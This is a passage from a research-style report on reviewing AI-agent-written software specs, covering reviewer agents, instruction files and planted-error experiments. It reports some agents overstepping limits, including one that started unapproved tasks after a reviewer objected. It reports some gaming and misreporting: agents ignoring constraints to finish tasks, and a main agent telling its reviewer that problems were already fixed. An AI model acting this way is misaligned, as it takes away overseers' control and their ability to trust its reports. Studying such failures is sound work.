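| The fault is visible in the document | The text gives ten events, but the list has twelve | 88.4% | 87.5% |

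The 0.2% results from the study's design, because Farrag had discarded any wrong value that a reviewer could catch from the document alone. The first row is more informative. Even a model that reads every word failed to catch more than a third of the missing decisions, compared with about an eighth of the visible faults. The two types weren't matched for difficulty, so the size of that gap is only a rough guide.

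Reading the document again barely helped. When two reviews of the document had missed an omission, the model found it on a third review in 11 of 140 cases. When given the conversation between the developer and the agent, it found the omission in 121 of 140. Listing the kinds of defect to look for made no difference to omissions either, and the model found 62.9% of them with a general request for a review. The model lacked information about what the developer and the agent had agreed on.

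These percentages don't transfer to people, who get bored and skip things. Farrag also used AI models to write the conversations and to judge which defects each review had found. But the reason for the misses should apply to any reader. A colleague who opens the spec for the first time is in the same position as the model that reviewed it without the conversation, and can't make up for the missing information by reading more carefully. A developer who spent an hour discussing the feature with the agent remembers at least some of what they agreed, so is closer to the model that had the conversation.

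The retention rule is an extra decision. Farrag didn't plant any of those, so the rule doesn't fit any of the three rows. No decision is missing, the rule contradicts nothing that anyone agreed, and the document is consistent. Memory of the conversation helps less with an addition like this, because the subject never came up. To catch it, the owner has to ask where each line came from, as well as whether it is clear and sensible. Most of the owner's corrections in the example dealt only with whether the lines were clear and sensible.

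### Has anyone tested specs of different lengths?

No experiment appears to have had people review agent-written specs of different lengths with planted defects. Farrag's is the closest from 2026, but its reviewers were AI models and it didn't vary the length of the documents. Farrag lengthened the conversation for 15 of the documents from around 2,000 words to around 10,000, and the model still found 92% of the missing decisions, which suggests that the extra text did little to hide them. This result covers only one AI model reading background material, so it gives no reason to think that a tired developer would do as well with a long spec.

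The claim that human reviewers miss more defects in longer specs is plausible but untested. It relies on inspection research, in which faster readers found a smaller share of the errors, and on the assumption that people read long specs faster.

The missing experiment on document length wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could write one set of decisions for a feature and have an agent present it in 300, 1,300 and 2,600 words. The longer versions would have to add only repetition, boilerplate and background, so that they don't describe a more complicated feature. Each version would contain the same wrong value, missing decision and unrequested rule. With no time limit, the results would show whether reviewers find as many of these problems in the longer versions by spending more time on them. With a fixed limit, such as 15 minutes, the results would show how the extra text affects the number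 of problems they find.

### When a draft brings a misunderstanding to light

The comparison so far has been between reviewing a finished draft and an ideal reviewer who starts from a clean sheet. In practice, when there is no spec, the agent usually makes the same decisions in the code. It might still have kept deleted reviews for 24 months, or forever, and the owner would have had no line in a spec where they could shorten that period.

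A draft also gives people something to disagree with. Few shop owners could list everything a review system needs, but many would recognise a false statement about their own shop. The rule about order numbers, for example, may prompt the owner to think of gifts for the first time. The practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed used plans similarly, to check whether the agent had understood them. They put more effort into planning for large features and unfamiliar systems, and one said early attempts without a plan had ended in "a huge changeset that I cannot review".

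Farrag's results also support this. Given only the document, the model noticed 62% of the missing decisions, because the remaining text often pointed to a gap. For example, a design that requires logging can lead the model to ask what the logs do during tests. A six-word request would have given it far fewer clues.

Whether a draft helps or misleads probably depends on what the reviewer already knows about the particular decision. The very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions more often than the others, and Farrag's model caught nearly every wrong value once it had the agreement to check against. General experience seems to matter less. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers with more years of programming were no better at finding the planted problems. An owner who deals with gift returns every January would likely question the order number. The same owner may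 never have thought about how long to keep a deleted review, and so would have nothing to compare the agent's 24 months with.

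## What does the extra text buy?

The craft shop's spec had faults, but it put the 24 months in a line that the owner could have struck out. Defenders of detailed specs make the same point about larger systems. Microsoft (2026) argues that teams whose requirements and edge cases exist only in prompts get code quickly, but then face inconsistent implementations, harder reviews and rework. It says faster AI doesn't solve this, because the AI "cannot correct ambiguity that was never resolved". GEICO's *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development* adds that producing code is now easy, but knowing what code to produce and verifying it are still hard.

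Suppose a typical spec takes 15 minutes to review and a misunderstood feature takes an eight-hour day to rebuild. Review then saves as much time as it takes if it prevents one such mistake in every 32 features, and many teams probably misunderstand features more often than that.

This is a good argument for reading a spec, but a weaker one for reading a long spec. If a five-minute version with the main decisions would have prevented the same mistake, the other ten minutes were wasted. The extra text is worth reading only if it improves the agent's work or helps people decide what they want. Most of the evidence compares some guidance with none, and very little compares more guidance with less.

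### Do agents work better with a plan?

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of plans and coding agents, partly supports the defence. It analysed 21,120 runs in which SWE-agent, a research agent, tried to fix real GitHub issues. (Felder and colleagues give the number of runs as 16,991, probably from an earlier version.) The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch. The researchers gave four language models this plan, no plan, or one of six variations.

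| Change to the standard plan | Effect on the number of issues fixed |
|---|---|
| No plan at all | Fewer for all four models |
| No step for reproducing the bug | Fewer for all four models |
| No step for checking the patch | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Fewer for DeepSeek-V3, little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
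| A summary of changes at the end | Little change, except a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction test written after the patch | No consistent benefit |
| Standard plan repeated every five actions | More for all four models |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. In their records, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fell back on habits from training when they had no plan, and these often included reproducing the bug. When they had a plan that left this step out, they reproduced bugs less often. The omission seems to have discouraged a useful step they would otherwise have taken. DeepSeek-R1 did worse for a different reason. With the shorter plan, it often wrote its commands in the wrong format (on 349 issues).

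Agents also departed from their plans. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easier bugs, and Devstral-small kept writing the test before the patch even when the plan put it afterwards. Departing from a plan can be sensible. After allowing for chance, Liu and colleagues found 4 to 16 issues per model that the agent fixed only without a plan. In these cases, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing the code to pass it.

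These results are about a four-step procedure that was the same for every bug, whereas a spec package describes one feature and is usually many times longer. The study is good evidence that a few lines of sound guidance help an agent, at least with the smaller or older models tested, but it doesn't show that 1,300 words help more than 300. It also gives approvers a reason to be careful, because if a bad plan is worse than none, approving a design unread can leave the project worse off than having no design.

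### Instruction files and the cost of obeying them

Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files are closer to specs in length, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. The agents worked with no instruction file, one written by an agent or, in the lesser-known projects, the developers' own. The developers' files averaged 641 words.

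| Instruction file | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Agent-written, lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developer-written, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | about +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the files helped or hurt. But the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' files on the same tasks, which slightly supports having a person write or edit the text.

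Costs rose because the agents followed the instructions in the files, including unnecessary ones. They ran more tests, searched more files and read more of what they found. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

Some of the text had no visible use. Three of the four models almost always included an overview of the code base when they wrote an instruction file, but agents with an overview reached the relevant files no sooner than agents without one. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that file length did not significantly affect the results. This finding is the closest thing to a test of whether agents benefit from longer documents, and it does not support the idea that they do. The researchers recommend including only specific instructions that the agent could not get from the code base.

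Other researchers found that the files saved money. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla et al., 2026) reports that agents with such a file produced an average of 4,591 output tokens instead of 5,745 and took 130 seconds instead of 163, both reductions of about 20%. Much of the token saving came from a few very expensive runs.

A third experiment suggests how both results could be right. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code solved the task in 53.3% of runs without the instruction file and 55.6% with it, while Codex did so in 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

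But one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks, so the difference could be chance. It makes sense, though, because an agent can't tell that a test suite is slow until it has waited for it. Text probably saves money when it states a fact that the agent would otherwise be slow to discover, and wastes money when it repeats what the agent can look up in seconds.

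Instruction files are an imperfect stand-in for specs. Khatri found that in near-misses, agents had usually failed at design or precise coding rather than for lack of knowledge about the project. In one task, the software needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. A general file about the project wouldn't have prevented this, but a feature spec with a single acceptance criterion about renewing the token in time could have.

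### More requirements for the agent to miss

A requirement only helps if the agent follows it. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of agent frameworks, describes Spec Kit's biggest weakness as its reliance on the agent to interpret the documents well.

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei et al., 2026) measured how well agents follow stated constraints. It added 2,836 constraints, about eight per task, to 358 coding tasks from real projects. The constraints included changing only certain files, reproducing a bug before fixing it, and reporting which commands the agent had run. Software then checked the finished code and the record of the agent's actions.

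Claude Opus 4.8 running in Cline did best among 19 combinations of model and agent software. It met 70.1% of the individual constraints but satisfied every checklist item in only 19.0% of the tasks. The most common failures involved the order of steps, tool use and the reporting of work.

The constraints didn't seem to reduce task completion. In the 14 combinations run both with and without them, average completion changed by just +0.7 percentage points. But Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent can complete a task by ignoring a constraint, so this doesn't show that the agents could both complete the tasks and meet all the constraints.

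These constraints mostly govern how the agent works, whereas a spec's acceptance criteria mostly describe what the software does. Agents may well follow acceptance criteria more reliably, because a test can check many of them while the agent is still working. Small failure rates still add up. Suppose an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others:

chance of meeting all *n* criteria = 0.95ⁿ

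The chance is 81% with four criteria and 44% with 16, the number Kiro wrote for Böckeler's small bug. Leaving out 12 criteria wouldn't improve the software, and if they matter, the team should want to know when the code fails them. But if the 12 are padding, someone still has to check the code against them, and the agent may spend time repairing failures that don't matter.

### Is the software better?

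The largest test of whether specs lead to better software is Hill's *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (2026), which covers 88,052 pull requests in 119 open-source repositories. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, Hill identified spec-driven work from signs in the pull request, such as a linked issue, a reference to a specification or design document, or structured requirements in the description. The study therefore measures something different from the documents that Kiro and Spec Kit produce.

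Those signs suggest that somebody wrote down what the change was for. A pull request that links to a two-line bug report could therefore show a sign of spec-driven work, while a change built from three long Kiro files might show none if the developer didn't mention them in the description. Hill's data can help test whether stating a purpose goes with fewer defects, but not whether a generated spec package reduces them.

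*Spec Kit Agents* (2026) describes an experiment much closer to the documents in question, though far smaller. It evaluates a system that takes a feature through Spec Kit's spec, plan and task stages. The system searches the code base for relevant facts before each stage and checks the result afterward. The evaluation used 32 features in five repositories, with 128 runs in total under several configurations.

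The system raised quality, as judged by an AI model, by 0.15 points on a scale of 1 to 5, which is less than 4% of the range. Between 99.7% and 100% of the repositories' tests passed, so the tests left almost no room to show an improvement. The paper puts more weight on catching errors about the code base before later documents repeat them. This is a reasonable argument for checking specs against the code, but it isn't evidence that the specs themselves improved the software.

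Better specs tend to appear in projects with some signs of better code. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the documents in 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities, including completeness, consistency and whether someone could verify the requirements. They then compared the highest-scoring repositories with the lowest-scoring.

| Median for the group | Lowest-scoring third | Highest-scoring third |
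|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Code complexity per 1,000 lines | 162 | 137 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.092 |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 |

Although the difference in bug fixes was large, an automated scanner found nearly the same density of bugs in the two groups' code, and the small difference in density wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also counted a commit as a bug fix only if its message began with a word like "fix" or "hotfix", so a team that worded its messages differently would seem to fix fewer bugs. Across all the repositories, the correlation between spec quality and the share of bug fixes was weak, at −0.21.

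The number of contributors is another reason for caution. A project with a dozen contributors probably has more code review and more experienced people than one with three, and either could improve both the specs and the code. Claudino and colleagues therefore treat their results as hypotheses to test.

Their scores also measure quality rather than length, so even if good specs cause better software, longer ones might not. A project could gain points by covering more edge cases, which adds text, or by keeping design decisions out of the requirements, which shortens that file.

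A spec might also help later, when people review the code. InfoQ's *When Spec Driven Development Pays Off* describes a small, preliminary study in which reviewers checked AI-generated code against an approved spec. The spec didn't help them catch more bugs. The writer, who ran the study and believes in the approach, concludes that the spec made the bugs they did catch "accountable", presumably because reviewers could point to the requirement the code had broken. That could settle an argument between a client and a supplier.

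Practitioners report more benefit than these measurements show. Most of the 21 people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that specs made agents more reliable. Users said they got better code, did less debugging and could hand over larger tasks with less supervision. Tool makers emphasised that the agent no longer had to start "from zero every time".

None of them could separate this benefit from the improvement in models over the same period. One thought the gains had "largely to do with models becoming so much better". Another preferred direct prompting to detailed plans. A team on Reddit that had used spec-driven development for months, and had measured the extra tokens and time it took, concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". A developer who adopted Spec Kit in late 2025 and has since changed models several times would almost certainly have seen better results with or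 without the specs.

### Drafting as a way to find out what you want

Specs could be worth writing even if they didn't help the agent, because people often don't know exactly what they want until they try to describe it. One interviewee told Agarwal and colleagues that writing a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself". Another reads the agent's draft while asking "is that what I want?" The draft can show readers which decisions they haven't yet made. Practitioners on Reddit particularly valued the questions agents asked along the way.

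A few interviewees found it a burden to put everything into words. Others couldn't do so in advance, and built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea. The craft shop's owner might learn more about reviews by spending ten minutes on a rough working form than on a list of acceptance criteria.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the advantage over vibe coding may come from developers stating their goals before delegating the work, and less from the agent having a spec to read. If so, other ways of planning first should also help, including the plan modes built into coding agents. This is only one explanation that fits their interviews, and they propose to test it by having developers do the same tasks under three conditions, then repeating the comparison with newer models.

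The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented success rates.

| Condition | If the agent needs the text | If stating goals is what helps |
|---|---|---|
| No spec | 60% | 60% |
| Spec written, but withheld from the agent | 62% | 72% |
| Spec written and given to the agent | 75% | 75% |

In both outcomes, specs raise success by 15 points. In the first, 13 of those points come from giving the agent the text, so detail may be worth the reading time. In the second, 12 come from the thinking that went into the text, so a short list of goals might do nearly as well as a long document.

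The experiment would need one more condition to answer the question for Kiro and Spec Kit, because their users mostly have an agent write the draft. A user who types "Add a review system for products" and approves the result unread has stated almost none of the goals they would have had to state to write the spec themselves. If the benefit comes from stating goals, that user loses most of it, however good the draft is, but if it comes from the text, the unread spec could still help the agent. Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing people who write the goals themselves, people who correct an agent's draft and people who only approve one.

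### When colleagues read the spec too

A spec can also help people understand each other. Agarwal and colleagues heard this mainly from the few organisations where specs passed between developers and people in other roles. A product owner told one interviewee, "Now I see what my developers are doing". Another interviewee's team had moved much of its communication into the spec, and a third team depended less on product managers and architects than before.

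Developer-only teams gained much less. For some, the spec was one more document to read during a review, and one interviewee described the change as "Not a ton". A solo developer said specs had improved communication with the coding agents but not with other people. Most of the tool makers said specs were meant to help collaboration but did not report seeing it improve.

Projects with good specs had more contributors. Claudino and colleagues suggest this may be because a clear spec helps newcomers learn what a project is for and where its limits are. They acknowledge that larger teams may instead put more effort into their specs.

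Much of the extra text makes it harder for the product owner to see what the developers are doing. ThePO can learn that from the user stories and acceptance criteria, and is unlikely to get much from a list of file paths. The developer who checks the detail now also isn't always the one who benefits from it. A colleague or an agent may find it useful in six months, if it is still accurate.

### Detail that goes out of date

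Implementation detail is the part most likely to become inaccurate. Suppose the craft shop's spec has these two lines:

> Only shoppers who bought a craft can review it.
>
> The review form uses the StarInput component in forms/rating.tsx.

The first line stays true until the shop changes its policy, but the second becomes false as soon as a developer renames the component or moves the file, even though shoppers would notice no difference. Most specs with implementation detail name things like these, but none of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed mentioned this drawback.

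An outdated line can do harm when an agent rereads the spec for a later change. The agent may look for a component that no longer exists, or create a new one to match the description. Someone then has to work out whether the code or the spec is wrong. Böckeler's agent recreated existing classes from accurate notes, so outdated notes are unlikely to be safer.

Leaving out detail also causes problems. Claudino and colleagues interviewed a team whose spec described only the database. The agent had no other information, so its code came out "like a direct copy of the database". Another practitioner recalled that they had to redo large subsystems when constraints were missing. These are good reasons to include technical decisions that would be hard to reverse, but they don't justify listing every file the agent will change.

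How long the remaining detail stays useful depends on why the agent needs it. Better models may no longer need detail that makes up for an agent's weak skills, and some practitioners think this has already happened. One told Claudino and colleagues that there was no need to put numbers on requirements because "now the AI figures this out".

Other detail supplies facts that the agent cannot know. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, argue that needs people have never said or written down are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Even a highly skilled agent couldn't know that the craft shop's owner promised the sellers a right of reply to bad reviews. A better agent might ask whether sellers can reply, but somebody would still have to answer and record the decision.

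In April 2026, Thoughtworks described two camps among teams using coding agents. One uses minimal structure and relies on agents continuing to improve, while the other prefers defined workflows and detailed specifications. The minimal approach depends on agents noticing what they haven't been told. According to Claudino and colleagues, whether an agent detects missing information and asks about it still varies with the model, the prompt and the way the agent is set up. They propose testing this by removing one kind of detail from a spec at a time, such as what to do when an outside service fails, and recording whether the agent asks, makes an acceptable choice or breaks a constraint.

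## Can another AI agent do the reviewing?

A team with no time to read a long spec can give it to another agent to review. Four of the 13 tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed did most of their reviewing this way. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) describe one such reviewer agent in detail and report what it found in their projects.

Their workflow runs in Claude Code. The agent first interviews the user, one question at a time, and turns the answers into a record of product decisions. It then writes a spec, a plan and a task list, and the user has to approve each document before the next stage begins. Before each approval, the main agent calls a reviewer that works under four rules:

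- It runs in a separate session and should receive only the document's location and stage, not the conversation that produced it.
- It can read the document, its template and the earlier document it builds on, but it can't change anything.
- It looks for a fixed list of defects, with a different list for each type of document.
- It grades each finding as blocking, serious or an observation. The main agent fixes the blocking findings and passes the rest to the user.

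The reviewer's instructions also state that finding no defect is a legitimate answer and the expected one most of the time. Spec Kit has a similar read-only analysis step with fixed categories and severity levels.

### What the reviewer found

Abdo and Brom studied nine features in seven projects from September and October 2026. Reviewer reports survive for four of the projects.

| Document | Number reviewed | Blocking finding in first review | Reports | Blocking | Serious | Observations |
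|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision record | 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Spec | 4 | 4 | 37 | 35 | 60 | 90 |
| Plan | 4 | 3 | 32 | 11 | 58 | 89 |
| Task list | 4 | 4 | 27 | 18 | 26 | 68 |
| Execution and archive records | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 17 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 111 | 75 | 163 | 270 |

In the first review, 15 of the 20 documents had a blocking defect, including every spec and every task list. Only five of the 111 reports listed no defects. The most common blocking defects were technical claims without proof, subjective acceptance criteria, and task checks that nobody could run as written. The reviewer also cited specs six times for introducing new decisions. That check might have caught the craft shop's 24-month rule if the owner had first approved a decision record that didn't mention keeping deleted reviews.

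Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and they had no comparison group working without a reviewer. Nobody checked how many of the 508 findings were real defects, or how many defects the reviewer missed. The four projects with reports produced text rather than software: two technical books, a research dossier and Abdo and Brom's own paper. The counts show that a reviewer agent raises many objections to planning documents written by an agent, but they are only indirect evidence about software specs.

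A correct finding also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In one of the book projects, the main agent mistook an ambiguous reply for consent and added four tasks to replace a chapter's figures. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved them. Within two minutes, the main agent edited the tasks and started them without asking for approval. Abdo and Brom later ordered it to undo the replacement.

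### How many reviews are enough?

The workflow calls for one review per document, but the main agent often asked for more. In the three projects with transcripts, 51 of the 82 reviews were repeats, and they used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens. Thirty of the repeats followed a report with no blocking findings, and six of those found a blocking defect. The document had changed between reviews, so the earlier review may have missed the defect or the revision may have introduced it. Across all four projects, reviewing used at least 11.74 million tokens, or about 110,000 per report.

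Joël Abenhaim repeated the review far more often for the 189-file change described in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*. His agent checked its spec against the existing code 14 times, each time in a new session. It made about 85 corrections and raised the number of files it expected to change from 110 to 160, because it kept discovering dependencies. When the agent found nothing to correct in the 14th round, Abenhaim froze the spec and had the agent write the code. The agent then compared the code with the frozen spec in another 17 rounds and made 116 corrections before a person ran the program. Abenhaim saw no bugs on the first run or in about thirty later sessions. The work took three days and cost $2,430.

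The number of corrections didn't fall steadily. The fifth check of the code led to two corrections, but the eighth led to 13. Later, three rounds led to four corrections each before a round that led to ten, and the next two rounds found nothing. A round with few corrections is therefore weak evidence that few defects remain, which is consistent with the six blocking findings that came late in Abdo and Brom's projects.

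This was one change by one developer, who used his own company's agent and had no comparison case. Abenhaim only skimmed the spec, which ended up 55 pages long. Skimming was less risky for him than it would be for most approvers, because he had written the system himself and could easily test whether the change worked as he wanted. He also revised one interface decision after release, and comparing the code with the spec can't reveal that the developer will later want something else.

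### Does the reviewer need a fresh session?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a reviewer does better without seeing the conversation that produced a document. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song had five errors planted in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The last column combines the other two percentages into a single score, F1.

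| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New session with the document only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

The document-only review in a new session was significantly better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than either of the other two. An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage over all three, based on one of three runs. Song later corrected this and excluded a run with doubtful records. Language may also have affected the scores, because the reviews in new sessions were in English and the others were in Korean.

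Farrag's model, by contrast, found far more missing decisions when it had the conversation, because that was where the developer and the agent had agreed on them. A reviewer probably does best when it knows what the person decided but hasn't seen the drafting agent's arguments for the draft. Abdo and Brom's design comes close to this, because the reviewer of a spec also reads the approved decision record. In practice, though, the main agent added its own text to 39 of the 81 recorded prompts, including claims that it had already fixed earlier problems.

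### Can one misunderstanding pass through spec, code and tests?

Suppose the craft shop's owner wants customers to review a craft once they have received it, but the agent takes this to mean once they have paid. The spec uses the word "bought", the code checks for a payment, and the test confirms that a customer who has paid can post a review. All three are consistent, so a reviewer that compares them finds nothing wrong.

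Stronger tests don't solve this. Developers can measure a test suite's strength by making small changes to the program and counting how many make a test fail. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that a suite can get a perfect score on this measure while checking for the wrong business rule.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) show in *On the risk of coding before testing* that errors carry over from code to tests. They collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming tasks, then asked the same models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new session from the task description alone.

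Starting a new session wasn't enough. When the researchers gave a new session both the description and the faulty code, detection was about 13 percentage points lower than when they gave it only the description. The model seems to have treated the code as a guide to what the program should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found a similar problem with specs written in formal logic. When such a spec wrongly accepted a faulty program, it was usually because the faulty code had misled the model, not because the spec was too weak. An agent that checks a spec against existing code, as Abenhaim's did, could therefore copy an old bug into the spec.

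So separating the contexts helps, as long as the tester doesn't see the code first. But even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults. The researchers had deliberately picked faults that were hard to trigger, and some of the models were small.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and three small services with precise specs. The model's programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, so there was no shared misreading to catch. However, its own tests caught only 85.1% of 46 faults that the study had planted in working versions of the services, while tests written by the same model in a fresh context caught 95.4%. A verifier from another company, GPT-5.5, also caught 85.1%.

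A different model did help in a second experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which used the same 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, still missing 65. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. On the tutorials, which resemble specs more than the code does, every other model scored higher than Claude did under any condition.

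In both testing experiments, the verifier started from a correct description of the task. If the owner said "received" but the spec says "bought", a fresh reviewer that reads only the spec will accept "bought", whichever company made the model. Separate contexts and different models can reduce errors that arise after the spec is written, but not a misunderstanding already in it. To catch that, the reviewer needs the owner's own words or the owner's help.

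### Which defects need a person?

Kiro has an optional analysis step that tries to separate what software can check from what the user has to decide. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". But software can check whether a spec is clear, consistent and complete, as any good spec should be.

In Kiro's method, a language model translates each acceptance criterion into formal logic several times. If the translations fall into a few competing meanings, the criterion is probably ambiguous. A reasoning program then looks for situations where two rules conflict or no rule applies. Kiro presents each problem to the user as a question with two answers. In its example, one criterion says to "remove the record" of a property and another says to keep it for audits, so the user chooses between deleting the record and hiding it.

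The table sorts some defects the craft shop might face by who can catch them.

| Defect | Example | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to a missing file | The plan edits a file that doesn't exist | A simple script |
| Missing section | A user story has no acceptance criteria | A script or an agent |
| Contradiction | One rule erases a deleted review and another keeps a copy | An agent, but the owner chooses between them |
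| Vague criterion | "Reviews load quickly" | An agent, but the owner says how quickly |
| Unrequested decision | Deleted reviews stay on file for 24 months | An agent with a record of what the owner approved |
| Missing decision | The spec omits the sellers' right of reply | An agent with the same record, or the owner |
| Clear rule that is wrong for the shop | Reviews need an order number, which excludes people who received gifts | The owner |

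The tool spec-first checks for the first kind of defect with a script that opens every file and line a spec cites. A new agent with no chat history then reviews the spec against the code. In the example on the tool's website, the reviewer cuts drag-and-drop sorting from a to-do app because nobody asked for it. The reviewer could tell because the spec began with a one-sentence goal that listed the features the user wanted. A reviewer given only "Add a review system for products" would have to flag almost every line of the craft shop's spec or let most of them through.

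Agents can also help with the last kind of defect by asking questions. When Sion and April had a verifier work from the spec before it saw any code, it raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. It often noticed points that the researchers had deliberately left vague, but never asked whether an administrator could read every user's documents. Kiro's analysis also asks users to confirm behaviour that the spec allows or forbids. If users let a language model choose the answers, they still haven't said what they want.

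### Do automated findings shorten the reading?

A reviewer agent saves time if it fixes problems before a person sees the document, or if the person can safely stop checking for them. Abdo and Brom's reviewer also produced 433 serious findings and observations, about four per report. At a minute each, four findings would add four minutes to the 13 it takes to study a typical Spec Kit spec. To make up for that, the reader would have to save at least four minutes elsewhere, perhaps by no longer checking file names and cross-references.

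Some of that time would be spent on false alarms. In Song's first experiment, the document-only review in a new session produced an average of 4.5 findings per document, 3.1 of which matched no planted error. Some of those may have been real defects that Song hadn't planted.

Severity grades help only a little in choosing which findings to read. In Song's second experiment, the outside models graded 70% of the findings that matched a planted error as major or critical, but also 55% of those that didn't. About 30% of all their findings matched. Reading only the major and critical ones would raise that share to about 35%, but would miss three in ten of the matching findings.

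False alarms waste more time when they can stop the work. Sion and April found that the fresh verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Six of these blocks disappeared after the researchers corrected a fault in the software that ran the tests, but eight remained, and someone would have had to investigate each one.

Review can also make the document longer. Kiro's analysis turned five criteria for deleting a property into eight, adding rules for active leases, missing properties and cancelled deletions. These may well be useful, but the user has to read and judge them. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* recommends the step for complex features and for specs the agent generated without manual review, and says users can skip it for small features. Abdo and Brom's reviewer cited 21 kinds of defect in its blocking findings, and none of them was repetition or excessive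 length.

Nobody seems to have timed people reviewing a spec with and without a reviewer agent's findings. The closest evidence is the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers who started from ChatGPT's findings did not save significant time.

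## What makes the review lighter and still a real check?

With a reviewer agent, the person usually still has the original document to read, plus a list of findings. Other remedies give the person less to read, arrange it better, or change how the person reads it. Most are based on practitioners' habits or tool makers' advice. The best-tested one, reorganising the plan, made reviews longer.

### Save the full process for risky changes

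A team saves the most reading when the agent writes no spec at all. Only a few of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied used specs for every task. Interviewees who explained how they chose mostly went by size, using specs for large features and prompting the agent directly for bugs, prototypes and one-off scripts. The pattern was similar in the repositories, where an estimated 82% of specs described new features.

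Skipping the spec for a code change causes problems later because the existing specs still describe the old behaviour. One interviewee warned that a small change "might be related to 10 other features". Nobody described a team rule for which changes need a spec, and each person set their own threshold.

Size is also a poor guide to risk. In the craft shop, changing how long the site keeps deleted reviews takes one line, while a new page layout might take 300 lines and be easy to undo. Some practitioners used risk instead, and a simple calculation shows why that makes sense. Suppose a five-minute review would catch any mistake. If the layout has a 10% chance of a mistake that takes 20 minutes to fix, the review saves two minutes of repair on average, which is less time than it takes. If the retention rule has a 2% chance of a mistake that takes two working days to repair, the review saves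 about 19 minutes on average and is worth doing.

The three main tools all offer a lighter process, but they reduce different parts of the work. Kiro's *Quick Spec*, updated in August 2026, describes a mode that asks the user about scope, constraints and edge cases, then writes all three files without stopping. This removes the approval gates but doesn't shorten the files. A user who reads them afterwards may find that a wrong requirement has already shaped the design and the tasks. Kiro recommends the mode for prototypes and familiar features, and the standard process for high-stakes or unfamiliar work.

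GitHub's *Spec Kit* describes an optional route for bugs in which the agent assesses the report, fixes the cause and tests the fix. The maintainers also let small fixes to Spec Kit itself skip the full workflow. For features, a community preset called Lean Workflow limits the documents to a spec, a plan and a task list.

OpenSpec does the most to shorten the documents. Its *Concepts* page makes a "lite" spec the default, with short requirements, a clear scope and a few acceptance checks, and reserves fuller specs for changes such as data migrations, privacy concerns and work across teams. According to *Quickstart*, the agent writes a design file only when the change needs one, and *Examples & Recipes* adds that restructuring code without changing its behaviour needs no spec change. All of this is advice from OpenSpec's makers, who give no figures on how many mistakes each approach lets through.

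### Build in small pieces and try each one

GitHub promised at Spec Kit's launch that developers would review focused changes instead of "thousand-line code dumps", because the agent would split the work into tasks that can be built and tested separately. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 860 Microsoft developers about the AI tools they would like. Among those who wrote about development work, the most common wish was for help cleaning up old code through a series of changes small enough to review with confidence.

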